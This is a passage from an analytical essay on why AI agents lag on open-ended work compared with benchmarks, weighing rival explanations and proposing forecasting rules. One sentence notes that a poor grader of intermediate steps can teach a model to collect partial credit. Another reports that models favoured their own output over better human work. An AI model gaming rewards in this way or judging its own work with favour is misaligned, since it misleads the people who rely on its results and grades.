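In a second round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude gained 17 points from one version to the next while Astra gained none.

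In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents conduct AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Some of this gap comes from how evaluators define success. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while Epoch counts a task as automated only when the work meets every requirement. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 82% of the time would meet them all only about 2% of the time. Raising the rate for each requirement to 97% would raise the rate for all 20 to 54%. As in the earlier 20-step task, steady improvement can therefore look like continued failure until the work suddenly becomes usable. This has already happened with basic chart-making,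 which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

Benchmarks can also overstate what agents do in a workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

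Errors in METR's human completion times are unlikely to explain a difference that large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is about four months of progress at the current rate, compared with about 18 months for a factor of 33. Such an error would also hardly affect the doubling time. But Naam's ratios may partly reflect a different mix of tasks, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end, and much office work has neither.

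### Rival explanations

None of the agent failures at Epoch and METR looks like a hidden parity. At least four other explanations are possible, and each leads to different predictions.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the most common explanation. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because programs can check the results, and it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. On this view, weakness depends on whether a good grader exists, whatever the structure of the task. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits this well. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. A proof checker can verify the logic, but no comparable program can check whether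 the writing is clear. The logic and the writing are in the same paper, so a difference in subject or available information can't be why the logic is excellent and the writing poor.

Slow confirmation is partly a sampling problem, so the two accounts overlap. A model that gets 80% of its steps right can learn the 20-step task if each attempt takes minutes, because the developer can run enough attempts to collect many successes. If the task has the same structure but each attempt is a research project that takes months to evaluate, the developer may run only 200 attempts and see two or three successes.

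A second explanation is that the training data has gaps. This explanation predicts that agents will fail on inputs that are easy but rare, as in the 15 puzzle, and improve quickly once the developer adds examples. The hardness account predicts that more examples of the same kind won't help.

A third possibility is that developers invest in different practice tasks, so their models should have different weak spots even when the training methods are similar. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in 11 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering. Programs can check results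 in both mathematics and software, so neither the availability of graders nor a general limit of outcome reward explains why the models rank differently in the two fields. Differences between the base models could also contribute.

Finally, an agent may fail because it lacks information that an employee would have, such as what a client wants or why a colleague abandoned an earlier approach. In that case, the same model should do much better with the right documents, without further training. Missing information may explain part of Naam's gap, but not all of Epoch's examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still designed a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the faulty length limit itself.

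| Explanation | Where agents should be weak | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness under outcome reward | Tasks where complete solutions are extremely rare or partial solutions don't raise the chance of success, even with a perfect grader | Supervised steps, easier versions, partial credit or tools |
| No checkable reward | Tasks whose results need expert judgment or take a long time to confirm | A reliable and fast grader |
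| Gaps in training data | Unusual inputs, including very easy ones | Examples of those inputs |
| Developers' investment | Different tasks for different companies | More practice tasks of the neglected kind |
| Missing context | Work that depends on unwritten or private information | Supplying the information, without training |

Current evidence on agents supports the second and fourth explanations best, but it hardly tests the first. When agents fail at a task for which developers have no reliable reward, the failure doesn't show that training on such a reward wouldn't work. A fair test would compare tasks with equally good graders and equal amounts of training that differ only in whether a partly correct solution makes success more likely. If agents without tools did equally well on both kinds of task, the hardness account would have little value for forecasting.

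The explanations can also combine. Designing a useful evaluation takes judgment, many steps and knowledge of what METR needs, so a better grader alone might not be enough.

### What developers can change

Anyone who forecasts that agents will stay weak at a task is also predicting that developers won't fix the weakness. If the task is valuable, developers can pay experts for demonstrations, reward intermediate steps, add easier versions of the task to training, or give the agent a tool that handles the difficult part. In the Manufactoria experiment, rewarding the model for passing some of the tests was enough to get training started on puzzles it had never solved.

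Such remedies have drawbacks and don't always work, as the defences of KataGo show. Demonstrations require someone who can already do the task, and a poor grader of intermediate steps can teach a model to collect partial credit. For open-ended work, building a trustworthy grader may be as hard as doing the work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so they aren't yet reliable enough to be the graders.

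### Forecasting rules

The rules in the table differ in how much evidence supports them. The rules about checkable tasks are based on controlled experiments, though mostly with small models. The rule about open-ended work is based mainly on studies by METR, Epoch, and Kapoor and colleagues, which all tested tasks related to AI research, so it may not hold for other professions. The rule about differences between developers is based on a few comparisons between models from two companies.

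| Rule | When it applies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't infer that agents will fail because people find a task hard or nobody has solved it. | When comparing different kinds of task. Within software, human working time is a rough guide. | Human difficulty predicts agents' success across fields as well as it does within software. |
| Expect fast progress where programs can check results, attempts are cheap and the current model sometimes succeeds. | The developer trains on such tasks, and the successes aren't lucky guesses. | Many such tasks show no improvement after thousands of groups containing both successes and failures. |
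| Predict lasting weakness only if the model never succeeds in a large sample and has no partial credit, easier versions, demonstrations or useful tools. | Only for a stated training method, and only until the developer changes it. | Models regularly learn such tasks anyway. |
| Treat a weakness as temporary if a competitor's model doesn't share it. | The task is valuable, and both companies use similar methods. | The gap lasts through several releases despite targeted training. |
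| Don't infer reliability from a high average. | Opponents can choose the inputs, or rare failures are costly. | Well-funded attackers repeatedly fail to find weaknesses in systems with high averages. |
| Expect slower progress on open-ended work, with sudden jumps in usefulness. | Experts must judge the result, and nearly every requirement matters. | Scores on judgment tasks rise as fast as scores on coding over several rounds of testing, or usefulness grows gradually. |
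| Use workplace data instead of benchmark horizons to predict how much work agents will take over. | Real tasks have vaguer goals or need more background knowledge than the benchmark's. | Horizons measured inside companies catch up with those from benchmarks. |
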